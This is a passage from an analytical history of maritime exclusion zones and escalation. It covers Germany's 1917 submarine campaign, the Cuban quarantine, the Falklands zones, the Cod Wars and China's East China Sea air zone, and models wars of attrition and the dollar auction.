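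Washington regarded the *Sussex* pledge as a firm limit, but Berlin had reserved the right to withdraw it depending on how Britain behaved. The pledge so disgusted the German fleet commander, Reinhard Scheer, that he pulled his submarines out of the campaign against merchant shipping and used them to support the fleet.

### Holtzendorff's calculation

Submarines elsewhere kept sinking ships under the pledge, and by late 1916 the restricted campaign was destroying about 400,000 tons of shipping a month. On 22 December the chief of the naval staff, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), argued in a memorandum to the army's commander, Paul von Hindenburg, that this was too little. He wrote that Britain would have to ask for peace within five months if submarines could sink any ship without warning.

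He started with the ships that supplied Britain. Of about 20 million tons of British shipping, the armed forces, the Allies, coastal trade and repairs took up more than 12 million. Port statistics suggested that only 6.75 million tons were bringing in supplies. About 900,000 tons from Britain's allies and perhaps 3 million tons of neutral shipping raised the total to roughly 10.75 million.

Holtzendorff expected an unrestricted campaign to sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and to frighten at least two-fifths of the neutral ships away from Britain. The table below reconstructs his calculation for five months, in millions of tons.

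| | Restricted campaign | Unrestricted campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Neutral ships frightened away | 0 | 1.2 |
| Total lost to Britain | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Share of 10.75 million tons | about 18% | about 39% |

More than half of the extra effect (1.2 of 2.2 million tons) was to come from frightening neutrals. This explains why Holtzendorff wanted the campaign to begin on the day Germany announced it, leaving Britain and the neutrals no time to prepare. In 1915 Germany had given two weeks' notice and presented that as proof of goodwill.

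The timing also depended on food. Poor harvests in North America meant that Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. Holtzendorff wanted victory by 1 August 1917, before the next harvest, so the campaign had to start by 1 February.

He accepted that war with the United States was serious enough to justify every effort to avoid it, but he thought the Americans could do little in the time available. Their troops would have no ships to cross in, and American money could not replace sunken tonnage. German ships in American ports might have been useful to Britain, but he had arranged for their crews to damage them. He did not believe the United States would fight on alone once Britain gave up.

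The estimate looked impressive partly because of who had prepared it. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, found that Holtzendorff had recruited bankers, grain merchants and professors, who used sources ranging from *The Times* to the British corn-trade press. They also dismissed convoys, in which merchant ships sail together under escort, because they thought a group of ships would be an even better target. Even the plan's opponents mostly argued over the navy's statistics, which Herwig thought had closed off other options.

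On 9 January 1917 the Kaiser and his military and civilian leaders approved the campaign. Germany publicly justified it largely by citing the Allies' rejection of its peace offer in December. In another memorandum that month, which Gerard obtained from an official in Berlin, Germany argued that armed merchant ships were really warships. The German ambassador told the American government about the new policy on 31 January, a day before it took effect.

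### The tonnage target and the result

Abbatiello gives both sides' figures for the shipping that submarines sank, in gross tons.

| Month in 1917 | German figures | British figures |
|---|---|---|
| February | 520,412 | 497,095 |
| March | 564,497 | 553,189 |
| April | 860,334 | 867,834 |
| May | 616,316 | 589,603 |
| June | 696,725 | 674,458 |
| July | 555,514 | 545,021 |
| August | 472,372 | 509,142 |

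Holtzendorff had forecast 3 million tons of sinkings in five months. The total from February to June was about 3.26 million by the German count and 3.18 million by the British one, but Britain still did not ask for peace.

His 39 per cent is correct only if every ship sunk had been supplying Britain and Britain could replace none of them. Some of the ships sunk were serving other countries, and Britain could move ships from one use to another. It also took over neutral vessels, drawing on a world fleet about twice the size used in the German calculations. Germany had also counted on frightening neutrals, but it soon made agreements with the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries that let them go on trading with Britain.

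Britain also needed less shipping than Holtzendorff thought. He had assumed the British lacked the discipline for rationing and could not do without imported wheat. The government mixed other flours into bread, which saved about thirteen weeks' worth of wheat. It also forced farmers to plough up grassland and gave grain priority over other cargoes. Herwig pointed out that four ships a day could carry all the grain the country needed.

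Historians disagree about how close the campaign came to succeeding. Abbatiello thought that it nearly crippled the British economy. In April 1917 the head of the British navy, John Jellicoe, told an American admiral that he could see no solution. Herwig was more sceptical, noting that working-class families ate about as much bread, beef and milk in 1917 and 1918 as before the war. Germany also had far too few submarines. A naval study in 1914 had called for at least 222, but in 1917 only about 32 were on patrol at any one time.

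Germany could not simply continue until the plan worked, because Britain began adopting convoys in late April and had them fully running by the summer. A submarine that might previously have met one lone ship after another now had to find a single group in a large ocean and attack it past its escorts. Only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy were lost. But sinkings remained above 600,000 tons in June, and most of Holtzendorff's five months had passed before convoys had much effect, so his forecast of a British surrender would probably have failed even without them.

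The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war on 6 April. It did so partly because of the submarines, but Washington had also learned that Germany was offering Mexico an alliance against it. Holtzendorff was right that American troops would come slowly, as only 225,000 had landed in France by the end of 1917. But he had greatly underestimated what else the United States could contribute. American destroyers escorted convoys, and American credit helped Britain keep buying. The Americans also seized and used the German ships he had expected to be unseaworthy. Eighteen of them carried almost half of the 962,000 soldiers the US Navy escorted to France.

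The United States also stopped objecting to the British blockade and helped enforce it. Until then it had sent supplies to Germany's neutral neighbours, which Osborne called the greatest leak in the blockade. Germany had tried to cut off its enemy's imports, but the loss of these supplies reduced its own and helped to bring German civilian life to the point of collapse by the end of 1917.

Britain announced another "dangerous area" in the North Sea in January 1917. The Office of the Historian's *British declaration of a "dangerous area" in the North Sea* (1917) records that the United States protested on 19 February, more than two weeks after it had broken off diplomatic relations with Germany. The United States still objected to both sides' zones, but it retaliated with force only against Germany, whose zone depended on killing people without warning.

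### Why Germany held back and then stopped

Fear of American entry explains the German restraint of 1915 and 1916 well. The United States protested the sinking of the *Lusitania* but got no public concession. It threatened to break off relations after the attacks on the *Arabic* and the *Sussex*, and Germany made a public concession each time, although far fewer Americans had been harmed. The credibility and seriousness of the threat seem to have mattered more than the number of deaths.

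Germany also gave up fairly little by holding back, because it had too few submarines to gain much from an unrestricted campaign. It had an average of 48 available in 1915 and 58 in 1916, in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean together, compared with 111 in February 1917. In *Alfred von Tirpitz on German Declaration of Naval Blockade of Britain*, the navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz (1919), thought the first war zone somewhat premature but believed Germany should have stuck to it after announcing it.

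Germany ended its restraint while still expecting the United States to enter the war. The day before the decision, Hindenburg said that the army fully expected war with the United States, and added, "The situation cannot get any worse." In arguing for the decision, Holtzendorff wrote that unless Germany won before August, all the belligerents would be exhausted, which would be fatal for Germany.

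In the previous section's invented game, holding back was worth 0 to A, so A would not choose a contest worth −3. If A's position is getting worse and holding back is really worth −6, A does better to choose the contest, even if it is certain that B will fight. A threat of punishment deters much less when the other side already expects to lose by waiting. The German leaders may have misjudged what would happen if they waited. They did not foresee, for example, that revolution would break out in Russia within months.

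The belief that time was short cannot be the whole explanation, though. The navy had already argued for an unrestricted campaign in early 1916, promising victory within six months. Karl Helfferich, then the treasury secretary, replied in a secret memorandum that the promise was unproven and that the reaction could be "more fatal to us than the strongest conceivable injury of England" (extracts in The Spectator, 1917). The government held back then, but by January 1917 it had more submarines, a bad harvest abroad to exploit and a new army command that supported the navy.

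Germany also still had alternatives. In 1920 a German parliamentary inquiry, whose report Gay reprints, concluded that the German government had encouraged Wilson to attempt a peace move in 1916. Much of the other evidence about the decision comes from memoirs, and Gay cautions that people writing after the defeat may have distorted the record.

### Did the blockade cause the submarine campaign?

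Abbatiello presents the first submarine campaign as a response to the British blockade and the declaration of November 1914. Osborne also mentions the blockade, but gives more weight to frustration in the German navy, whose surface fleet could not break British control of the sea. He finds that the blockade had little effect in 1914 and 1915, so it is hard to argue that shortages drove Germany to declare its zone in February 1915. But German leaders could have been reacting to shortages they expected. Tirpitz told an American journalist in November 1914 that England wanted to starve Germany and that "we can play the same game".

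The timing is also evidence against simple retaliation. Hermann Bauer, the head of the German submarine service, proposed attacking merchant shipping in October 1914, before Britain declared the North Sea a military area. He may have been reacting to the blockade, since Britain was already intercepting trade, but he could not have been reacting to the declaration that Germany later complained about.

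The blockade probably mattered more to Germany's 1917 decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, because Germans had by then been living with worsening shortages. Herwig counted revenge on Britain for the shortages among the motives, along with faith in a new weapon, hopes of large territorial gains and fear of another winter at war. The German health office later blamed the blockade for 730,000 deaths, though historians still dispute the number.

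Jagow had defended the zone of 1915 to the Americans almost entirely as a response to British lawbreaking. Less than two years later, Holtzendorff argued in confidence to Hindenburg that submarines could win the war. He barely mentioned the blockade, except to compare British and German rationing. This suggests that by then the navy would have wanted the campaign even if Britain had let the food through. It does not show that the blockade was unimportant, since Hindenburg hardly needed a reminder of it.

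## What kept other zones and claims limited

The North Sea zones eventually brought a neutral great power into the war. Other states have declared zones or extended their claims with less damage. The United States stopped ships bound for Cuba in 1962 without fighting the Soviet Union. The 1982 war between Britain and Argentina stayed in the South Atlantic. Iceland pushed British trawlers out of a growing stretch of sea between 1958 and 1976. Since 2013, China has claimed a right to identify aircraft over much of the East China Sea. Useful points of comparison are what each state announced, what it enforced, what its rival could do short of force, and what ended the dispute.

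### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American photographs showed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Sixteen missiles were already operational and could reach targets about 1,000 nautical miles away, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962) for 20 October. President John F. Kennedy expected about fifty by mid-December.

Kennedy's advisers had drafted two plans. General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike at once, before the Soviets could hide the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, replied that bombing would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. He thought the 800 planned sorties would kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion, and he doubted Moscow would accept this without a very major response.

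The other plan, a blockade, could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, as the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had pointed out the day before, but it appealed because it gave both sides time. In Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asks for an action followed by a pause in which the great powers could step back. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wanted to leave the Soviets room to retreat. American intelligence also estimated that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through.

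Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin", according to the History News Network. He thought a blockade might also bring reprisals in Berlin, but he chose it and had the military prepare an air strike in case it failed.

The administration tried to keep the aim narrow. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, wanted to stop oil shipments as well. Rusk objected that this would blur the difference between removing the missiles and overthrowing Fidel Castro, and Kennedy decided to leave oil out for the time being. His order, *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962), covered missiles, bombers, their weapons and supporting equipment, but it let the government add other goods later.

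The wording also mattered. Officials called the measure a "quarantine" because other governments might have read "blockade" as an act of war, according to the U.S. Navy's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*. The Organization of American States approved it by 19 votes to none. Llewellyn Thompson, one of Kennedy's experts on the Soviet Union, had advised that Moscow cared about legality.

Kennedy announced the quarantine on the evening of 22 October, and it took effect 39 hours later. Thompson had asked for at least 24 hours' notice so that the Soviet government could send instructions to its captains. In January 1917 Germany had deliberately given one day's notice. A captain bound for Cuba could turn round, submit to a search or go to another port of his choice. The navy could use force only in self-defence or if a captain refused to comply, and only as much as it needed.

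The quarantine left the next decision to Moscow, which would have had to start the fighting to get its weapons through. By 25 October Soviet ships were turning away and apparently only tankers were still coming, according to the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The crew of the tanker *Bucharest* told the Americans that it was carrying oil, and they let it pass. The National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) notes that people in Havana celebrated its arrival, although the quarantine had never applied to oil.

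### How the design nearly failed

Soviet submarines were also in the area, and the Americans wanted them to surface and identify themselves. McNamara asked the navy for a suitable signal, and an admiral suggested practice depth charges. On 24 October the State Department sent the procedure to its embassy in Moscow to pass on to the Soviet government. The Americans did not know that each of the four submarines carried a nuclear torpedo.

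American ships and aircraft hunted one of them, B-59, on 27 October. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit. His recollections appear in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would blast the Americans and die doing it, but then calmed down, consulted two officers and surfaced.

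In another version, the danger came after the submarine surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the National Security Archive (2022) that American searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the way down from the conning tower. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was still in the tower, realised that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

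Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his public account in 1997 he avoided discussing nuclear weapons or his own part in the events. He confirmed the low-flying planes, the blinding lights and the cannon fire close to the submarine, and said that a captain might have dived by instinct, believing himself under attack. It is therefore uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing. But the quarantine's design depended on Moscow making the next decision, and a frightened captain may have been making it for a few minutes.

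On the same day, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane. That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) records Kennedy saying that returning fire could start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. He said the United States would bomb the missile bases in the extreme case. If the Soviets stopped work on the bases and made the missiles unusable under international supervision, the United States would end the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. It would also remove its missiles from Turkey within four or five months, provided the Soviets kept this secret.

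Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. The two sides recorded the Turkish part differently. On 30 October Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, 1962). In his own note of that date, Robert Kennedy wrote that Dobrynin had accepted that there was no arrangement (National Security Archive, *Memorandum for The Secretary of State*, 1962). The vagueness helped Washington, which did not want its allies to think it had traded away their defences.

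The U.S. Navy suspended active enforcement from 30 October while talks continued, and Kennedy formally ended the quarantine on 20 November in *Proclamation 3507* (1962). The quarantine had kept further weapons out and gained several days. The missiles left Cuba after the United States threatened to bomb them and made two concessions, so the quarantine alone does not explain their removal.

### The Falklands, 1982

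Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain sent a fleet to recover them. On 12 April a British Maritime Exclusion Zone extending 200 nautical miles from the islands came into force, and Argentine ships inside it became liable to attack. The British submarines already there had orders not to attack yet, because their presence alone was keeping Argentine commanders from risking their ships, according to the Royal Naval Association's *12 April Maritime Exclusion Zone enforced*.

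Argentina could have kept its fleet at home and negotiated. The United States was trying to mediate, and in late April Secretary of State Alexander Haig approved another message to Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri. But the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Argentina* also shows a British diplomat making sure Washington understood that British forces would not change their guidelines in the meantime.

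On 28 April Britain announced a Total Exclusion Zone, which would take effect two days later with the same outer limit, according to Hansard (1982). The area stayed the same but the list of possible targets grew. British forces could now fire without warning on ships and aircraft of any nation there, as the Royal Naval Association's *30 April Total Exclusion Zone comes into effect* describes it. (The San Remo rules, written twelve years later, would not let a navy attack a neutral ship merely for being in a zone.)

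On 23 April, Britain warned Argentina that the line would not protect Argentine forces that threatened the British fleet. Submariners World (2012), a naval history blog, summarises the British position as allowing attacks on threatening ships and aircraft outside the zone without further warning.

The submarine *Conqueror* detected the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* south-west of the zone on 30 April. The next day an Argentine admiral ordered his ships to find the British fleet and launch a "massive attack", and British intelligence intercepted the signal. On 2 May the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and her War Cabinet changed the rules of engagement to let the submarine attack outside the zone, according to the volunteer-written Military Wiki. *Conqueror* sank the cruiser that day. More than 300 Argentine sailors died, according to *Falklands conflict* (Forces News, 2022).

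Argentina claimed that the ship had been heading back to port. Critics focused on this and on the ship's position outside the zone. British officials had anticipated questions about the position. A catalogue entry for the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *FCO telegram 337 to UKMIS New York* describes instructions to diplomats at the United Nations on how to reply if pressed about it.

The Argentine navy seems to have been less surprised than the public. According to the Military Wiki, Argentine naval officers told the historian Martin Middlebrook they had understood that Britain might attack ships near the zone. The *Belgrano*'s captain, Héctor Bonzo, later called the attack legitimate. Under the law of war, an enemy warship is a lawful target anywhere on the high seas, whichever way it is heading.

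Many observers mistook the edge of the zone for the edge of the war. That was a reasonable reading, because it was a conspicuous line of the kind that Schelling expected rivals to use as a limit. Britain had also been treating it as one. British commanders would not have asked the War Cabinet to change the rules if they had thought the warning of 23 April already gave *Conqueror* all the permission it needed. The British navy kept to this limit until ministers decided that protecting the fleet mattered more.

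Shortly after sinking the *General Belgrano*, Britain extended the area in which it would attack to within 12 miles of the Argentine coast. According to *General Map Showing Location of General Belgrano*, on the website British Empire, the sinking kept the Argentine fleet in port for the rest of the war. The extension may have helped reduce fighting between the fleets, but it came so soon after the sinking that it is hard to know how much it added. Argentine aircraft kept attacking British ships, and the war ended only when the Argentine garrison surrendered in June.

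Britain's aim probably did more than its exclusion zone to keep the war in the South Atlantic. Britain wanted the islands back and could retake them without invading Argentina. But it had to defeat the troops who held them, so even this limited aim required a war.

### The Cod Wars

Iceland extended its fishing limits to 12 nautical miles from its coast in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975, claiming the sole right to control fishing within them. British trawlers had long fished these waters and continued to do so.

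Britain had already found that it could do little short of force. When Iceland claimed waters out to 4 miles in the early 1950s, British ports refused Icelandic fish, which had been going mainly to Britain. The Soviet Union bought the fish instead. The United States then bought it too and encouraged other allies to do the same, perhaps because it feared Soviet influence, according to Atlas Obscura's *How Iceland Beat the British in the Four Cod Wars*. Britain gave in in 1956.

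In the later disputes, Icelandic patrol boats cut the cables that held British nets. The trawler lost its catch and gear, but the crew was normally unharmed. British warships tried to shield the trawlers, and the two sides' ships collided, sometimes on purpose. An Icelandic engineer died from an electric shock in August 1973 while repairing collision damage, and a cut cable seriously injured a Grimsby fisherman in February 1976. Given how often ships rammed each other, the low number of casualties was partly luck.

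Britain eventually accepted each new limit, usually in return for some fishing rights. *The Cod Wars and Today*, published by the maritime security centre CIMSEC, notes that in 1976 these rights were limited and temporary. Iceland had won four disputes against a great power, which Steinsson (2016) points out is not what the public or scholars would have expected.

One explanation is that fishing mattered more to Iceland than to Britain. By the mid-1970s it brought in 80 to 90 per cent of Iceland's export earnings, compared with about 1 per cent of British national income, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cod Wars and Lessons for Maritime Counterinsurgency*. In the invented game, B answers a determined A only if (1 − p)V is greater than c. The Royal Navy could have beaten Iceland's patrol boats, so p was close to zero, but Britain would still have had reason to hold back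 if c, the cost of fighting, was greater than V, the value of the fish.

Much of the pressure on Britain to settle came from within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), to which both countries belonged. No other member could replace Iceland's position in the North Atlantic, and American forces used its air base at Keflavik. In the dispute of 1971 to 1973, Iceland threatened to leave the alliance and evict the Americans, as the political scientists Vasquez and Owsiak recount. In 1975–76 it threatened to leave again and temporarily broke off diplomatic relations with Britain. The United States and other allies pressed Britain to settle.

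Neither NATO nor its members' objections stopped Iceland from making its claims. Membership may even have encouraged Iceland, since a small country outside NATO would have had no base to use as leverage and no allies to restrain Britain. NATO also served as a mediator, and Bakaki (2017) argues in *NATO's Mediation During the Cod Wars* that an organisation's choice of mediation technique is crucial.

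Vasquez and Owsiak found that domestic politics, by contrast, encouraged escalation in both Britain and Iceland in 1971–73, although both were democracies. This goes against one of the theories tested in Steinsson's *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?* (2015), that democracy, trade and shared institutions keep states at peace. Domestic politics helps explain why the two allies rammed each other's ships, but not why Britain gave way.

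The law of the sea was moving in Iceland's favour, but this does not explain every concession. Iceland imposed its 50-mile limit in defiance of the International Court of Justice, and Britain gave way in 1973 even though the court was on its side. By 1976 many more states supported a 200-mile limit, and the United Nations convention of 1982 wrote it into law, according to a student project for National History Day. This support probably made the last concession easier, because Britain could not have held its position for long. Britain adopted its own 200-mile fishing limit from the start of 1977.

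Iceland's greater stake and its leverage over NATO therefore explain the pattern best. But their effects are hard to separate, because both were present in the disputes over the 50-mile and 200-mile limits.

### China's air zone over the East China Sea

An air defence identification zone is an area beyond a country's airspace where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. Many states have one, and it gives them no sovereignty over the area. In November 2013 China announced a zone over much of the East China Sea, including islands that Japan controls and China claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Air Defense Identification Zone (ADIZ)*, China had not formally consulted its neighbours, and its first statement seemed to threaten force against aircraft that ignored the rules.

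Within a week the United States had flown B-52 bombers through the zone. China played down the challenge. Japan said it would continue its patrols and made its airlines disregard the Chinese rules, as RANE reported in *China's New Air Zone Poses a Test for Rivals* (2013). South Korea also refused to recognise the zone, and in December it extended its own so that the two overlapped. A pilot could reject China's claim simply by flying on and saying nothing, and China could avoid a fight by not responding.

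China has enforced the zone mostly with radio calls and escorts. In a video that Ng described in *Chinese fighter pilot issues warning to foreign aircraft in East China Sea*, a Chinese pilot told a foreign crew to report its nationality and purpose. Jiang (2025) reported in *China says response to Japanese planes' actions reasonable, professional* that the Chinese defence ministry cited the zone in July 2025 when it defended its pilots' treatment of Japanese reconnaissance planes. There is no public record of China firing on an aircraft for ignoring the zone's rules.

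China treats its neighbours' zones much as they treat its own. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that four Chinese and four Russian military aircraft entered South Korea's zone in June 2023 and that South Korea sent up fighters. Japan sent up fighters to monitor Chinese aircraft over the East China Sea in June 2026, according to a notice from its Ministry of Defense, *Chinese aircraft activity around Japan* (2026), and again in August, according to another ministry notice. These notices show that Japan monitors Chinese aircraft, but they provide little evidence of how China runs its own zone.

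China may have made a claim it could not enforce and that its rivals safely ignored. Connable, Campbell and Madden (2016), in *Stretching and Exploiting Thresholds for High-Order War*, were more worried. They saw the zone as part of a strategy of "threshold stretching", in which a state uses measures short of war to shift the point at which its rivals would fight, and they judged the American responses mostly ineffective. They went too far in writing that China had expanded its national airspace, since an identification zone does not do that. But the July 2025 statement gives their wider argument some support. Twelve years after China declared the zone, Japan was still flying its patrols, but China was using a rule that Japan rejected to justify sending fighters to meet them.

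More dangerous encounters have happened outside the zone. On 6 December 2025 Chinese carrier-based fighters directed radar at Japanese F-15s south-east of Okinawa, on the Pacific side of the island, according to the Research Institute for Peace and Security's *East Asian Maritime Security* (2025). Pilots can take this as preparation to fire. Calm inside the zone is therefore weak evidence of calm in the wider rivalry. The dispute remains unresolved, and the two sides have kept their positions for almost thirteen years.

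### Five possible conditions

The cases suggest five conditions that might keep a widening limited. The table gives a judgement on each.

| Condition | Cuba | Falklands | Cod Wars | East China Sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded aims | Supports | Mixed: the war stayed local but was still a war | Counts against: Iceland's aims kept growing | Unclear: a territorial dispute lies behind the rules |
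| A usable way out | Supports | Counts against: talks failed | Supports | Not tested: nobody had to back down |
| Enforcement without killing | Supports, narrowly | Absent: more than 300 died in one attack | Supports, with some luck | Supports |
| A shared ally | Absent | Counts against: American mediation failed | Supports | Absent |
| A rival able to ignore the claim | Absent for weapons, present for oil | Absent | Partly present: trawlers fished on under escort | Supports |

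Limited aims mattered most in Cuba, where the Soviet Union could give up the missiles and still keep its ally. Iceland shows that they are not always necessary. Each of its claims was precise, but after claiming 12 miles it went on to claim more on two occasions, and the disputes still stayed limited.

A way out works by making retreat less painful, as the invented game illustrates. In its second version, A refused to withdraw because it would lose 4 by withdrawing and only 3 by persisting, so B accepted the widening. Suppose B can offer A something worth 2 in return for withdrawal, giving up 2 itself. A would then lose only 2 by withdrawing, so it would withdraw. B would end up with −3 by answering, much better than the −10 it gets by accepting, so it would answer. The offer therefore makes B's threat believable again, and if A foresees this, it does not widen the area in the first place.

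But the concession must be worth no more than 4 to A. If it were worth more, A would gain by widening the area and then accepting the concession to back down, and it would have a reason to do so again. In the Cuban case, each government could believe that its concessions did less harm than a war would have. Iceland won its whole claim each time and went on to claim more.

A side finds it harder to retreat once its people have been killed. The usual methods of enforcement in the Cod Wars and over the East China Sea were unlikely to kill anyone, although the collisions between ships off Iceland were more dangerous. Cutting a net or making a radio call can fail without leaving either side with deaths to avenge. But mild enforcement may also be a sign that the sides already had little desire to fight. In the East China Sea, nobody gets hurt because China does not insist on compliance, so mild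 enforcement there is almost the same thing as the rival's ability to ignore the claim.

The Falklands case counts against the idea that a shared ally keeps a dispute limited. The United States was allied with Britain through NATO and with Argentina through the Rio Treaty, but its mediation failed. Iceland had a more specific advantage because it hosted the base at Keflavik, which the United States, Britain's most important ally, wanted to keep. A shared ally may matter only if it is willing and able to put pressure on one side.

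None of this proves that the conditions limit escalation. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases were also chosen because they stayed limited in at least one respect, so they can't show whether the same conditions were just as common in conflicts that spread. The North Sea gives some reason to think they might have been. Germany's *Sussex* pledge of 1916 also offered a way out and a less deadly form of enforcement, but it held for only about nine months. A proper test would select zones and claims without regard to how they ended and record the conditions before looking at the outcomes.

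"Limited" also means different things in these cases. In Cuba it meant avoiding a war, and in the Falklands it meant keeping one in the South Atlantic. The Cuban quarantine might have started a nuclear war if the way down from the conning tower of the Soviet submarine B-59 had been clear, even with the same aims, the same notice to captains and the same offer of a way out.

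## Attrition when neither side withdraws

In the three-move game, A and B settled their dispute in a single contest that reduced each side's payoff by 8. A war of attrition has no decisive moment like this. Losses build up month by month, and neither side knows in advance how large its own will be, because that depends on how long its rival holds out.

### A contest with no set end

Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Each loses c a month while both stay in. When one gives up, the other takes the prize, and neither recovers its losses.

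The two sides cannot both plan to wait the same fixed time. *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) explains that if A expected B to quit after twelve months, A would hold out slightly longer and win. Two equal sides that behave alike must therefore be unpredictable to each other. Governments can be unpredictable without choosing at random, because a rival usually cannot see the pressures that will make them quit.

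Let r be the chance per month that B gives up. Staying in for another month costs A an amount c and gives it a chance r of winning V, which is worth rV. If rV were more than c, A would never quit, and if it were less, A would quit at once. A is willing to do either only if rV = c, so B must give up at the rate

r = c/V.

By the same reasoning, A also quits at a rate of c/V a month. Since the contest ends when either side quits, it ends at a rate of 2c/V a month and lasts V/(2c) months on average. Each side loses c a month, so on average each loses V/2 and together they lose V, the full value of the prize.

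If V is 100 and c is 5, each side has about a 5 per cent chance of giving up in any month. The contest lasts ten months and costs each side 50 on average. Each side wins 100 half the time, so its average winnings are also 50 and its average net gain from entering is zero.

Each side stays in because quitting would not recover what it has spent. However long the contest has lasted, another month costs 5 and offers a 5 per cent chance of winning 100, so staying is never worse than quitting. About one contest in seven lasts more than twenty months. By then each side has spent more than the prize is worth, and even the winner would have done better to stay out, although neither side made a mistake in any single month.

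### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971) presented a similar trap as an auction in *The Dollar Auction game*. The highest bidder wins a dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay their bids. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B a dollar. If A stops, it loses 95 cents. If it bids $1.05 and B stops, it loses only 5 cents. B then has the same reason to raise its bid, and the bidding can go far beyond a dollar.

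O'Neill's *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (1986) works out how rational players with limited money would bid. Bids rise in 5-cent steps, the players cannot collude or threaten each other, and a player stops when bidding and stopping would leave them equally well off. Suppose each player has $2.50 and knows the other does too.

A bid of $2.50 wins, because nobody can beat it. A player who had already bid $1.55 would therefore rather add 95 cents and win the dollar than stop. A rival who had bid less would have to add at least a dollar to reach $2.50, so the rival would not challenge a bid of $1.55, and that bid also wins. By the same reasoning, a player who had bid 60 cents would add 95 cents to reach $1.55, so the first bidder should open with 60 cents. The other player stays out, and the first makes 40 cents.

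Limited budgets remove the escalation, but bidders must know them exactly to choose the right opening bid. That bid is 95 cents when each side has $2.85 and 5 cents when each has $2.90. States rarely know each other's resources that precisely. Leininger (1989) re-examined the game in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations* and found strategic considerations that lead to new ways of bidding. Spite can also bring the escalation back, because a bidder who enjoys the other's losses will keep bidding when a purely selfish one would stop.

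A bidder in this auction can also jump to a sum that makes further competition pointless, but neither side in the war of attrition can take the next ten months of losses in advance to show that it will stay.

### When one side cares more

Suppose the prize is worth 200 to A and still 100 to B, and each side loses 5 for every month it stays. B's exit rate must make A indifferent between staying and quitting, so it is 5/200, or 2.5 per cent a month. A's exit rate must make B indifferent, so it is 5/100, or 5 per cent a month. Each side's exit rate therefore depends only on its rival's monthly loss and how much its rival values the prize.

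A values the prize twice as much as B but, oddly, gives up at twice the rate in this equilibrium, so B wins two contests out of three. In other equilibria, one side is sure that the other will never quit, so it quits at once. The basic model does not determine which side should be the stubborn one.

Doubt about whether a rival will ever yield can determine which side concedes. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson gave each player an "irrational" strategy as well as a rational one. They showed that this can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player concedes immediately. Being more impatient makes a player weaker.

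Suppose, for example, that A and B each think there is a 1 per cent chance that the other will never yield. Each month that A holds out makes B think it more likely that A will never yield. A's exit rate is 5 per cent a month, so if A is still there after about 92 months, B can be certain that A will never yield. B's exit rate is only half as high, so its holding out is weaker evidence that it will never yield. After the same 92 months, A would think there was only a 10 per cent chance that B would never yield.

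An ordinary B would then quit immediately, since it could no longer win. But an ordinary A would have foreseen this and would not have quit shortly before. The two sides' plans are therefore consistent only if B usually quits at the start. With these numbers, B does so nine times out of ten. If each side's doubt is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, B does so 99 times out of a hundred. The more determined side now has the advantage, as one would expect.

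Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, reached a similar result by giving the contest a deadline. Small differences in perceived strength had large effects, and the side that seemed weaker conceded quickly. Greater uncertainty about a player tended to make her stronger. If these models are right, wars of attrition should rarely last for years unless the rivals look almost equally determined.

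### Iraq takes the war to shipping

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the land war soon became a stalemate. Iran destroyed Iraq's Gulf oil terminal early in the war, so Iraq exported its oil by pipeline. All of Iran's oil exports went by sea and helped pay for its war effort, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tanker War* (1988). Iraq could therefore attack tankers without risking any of its own.

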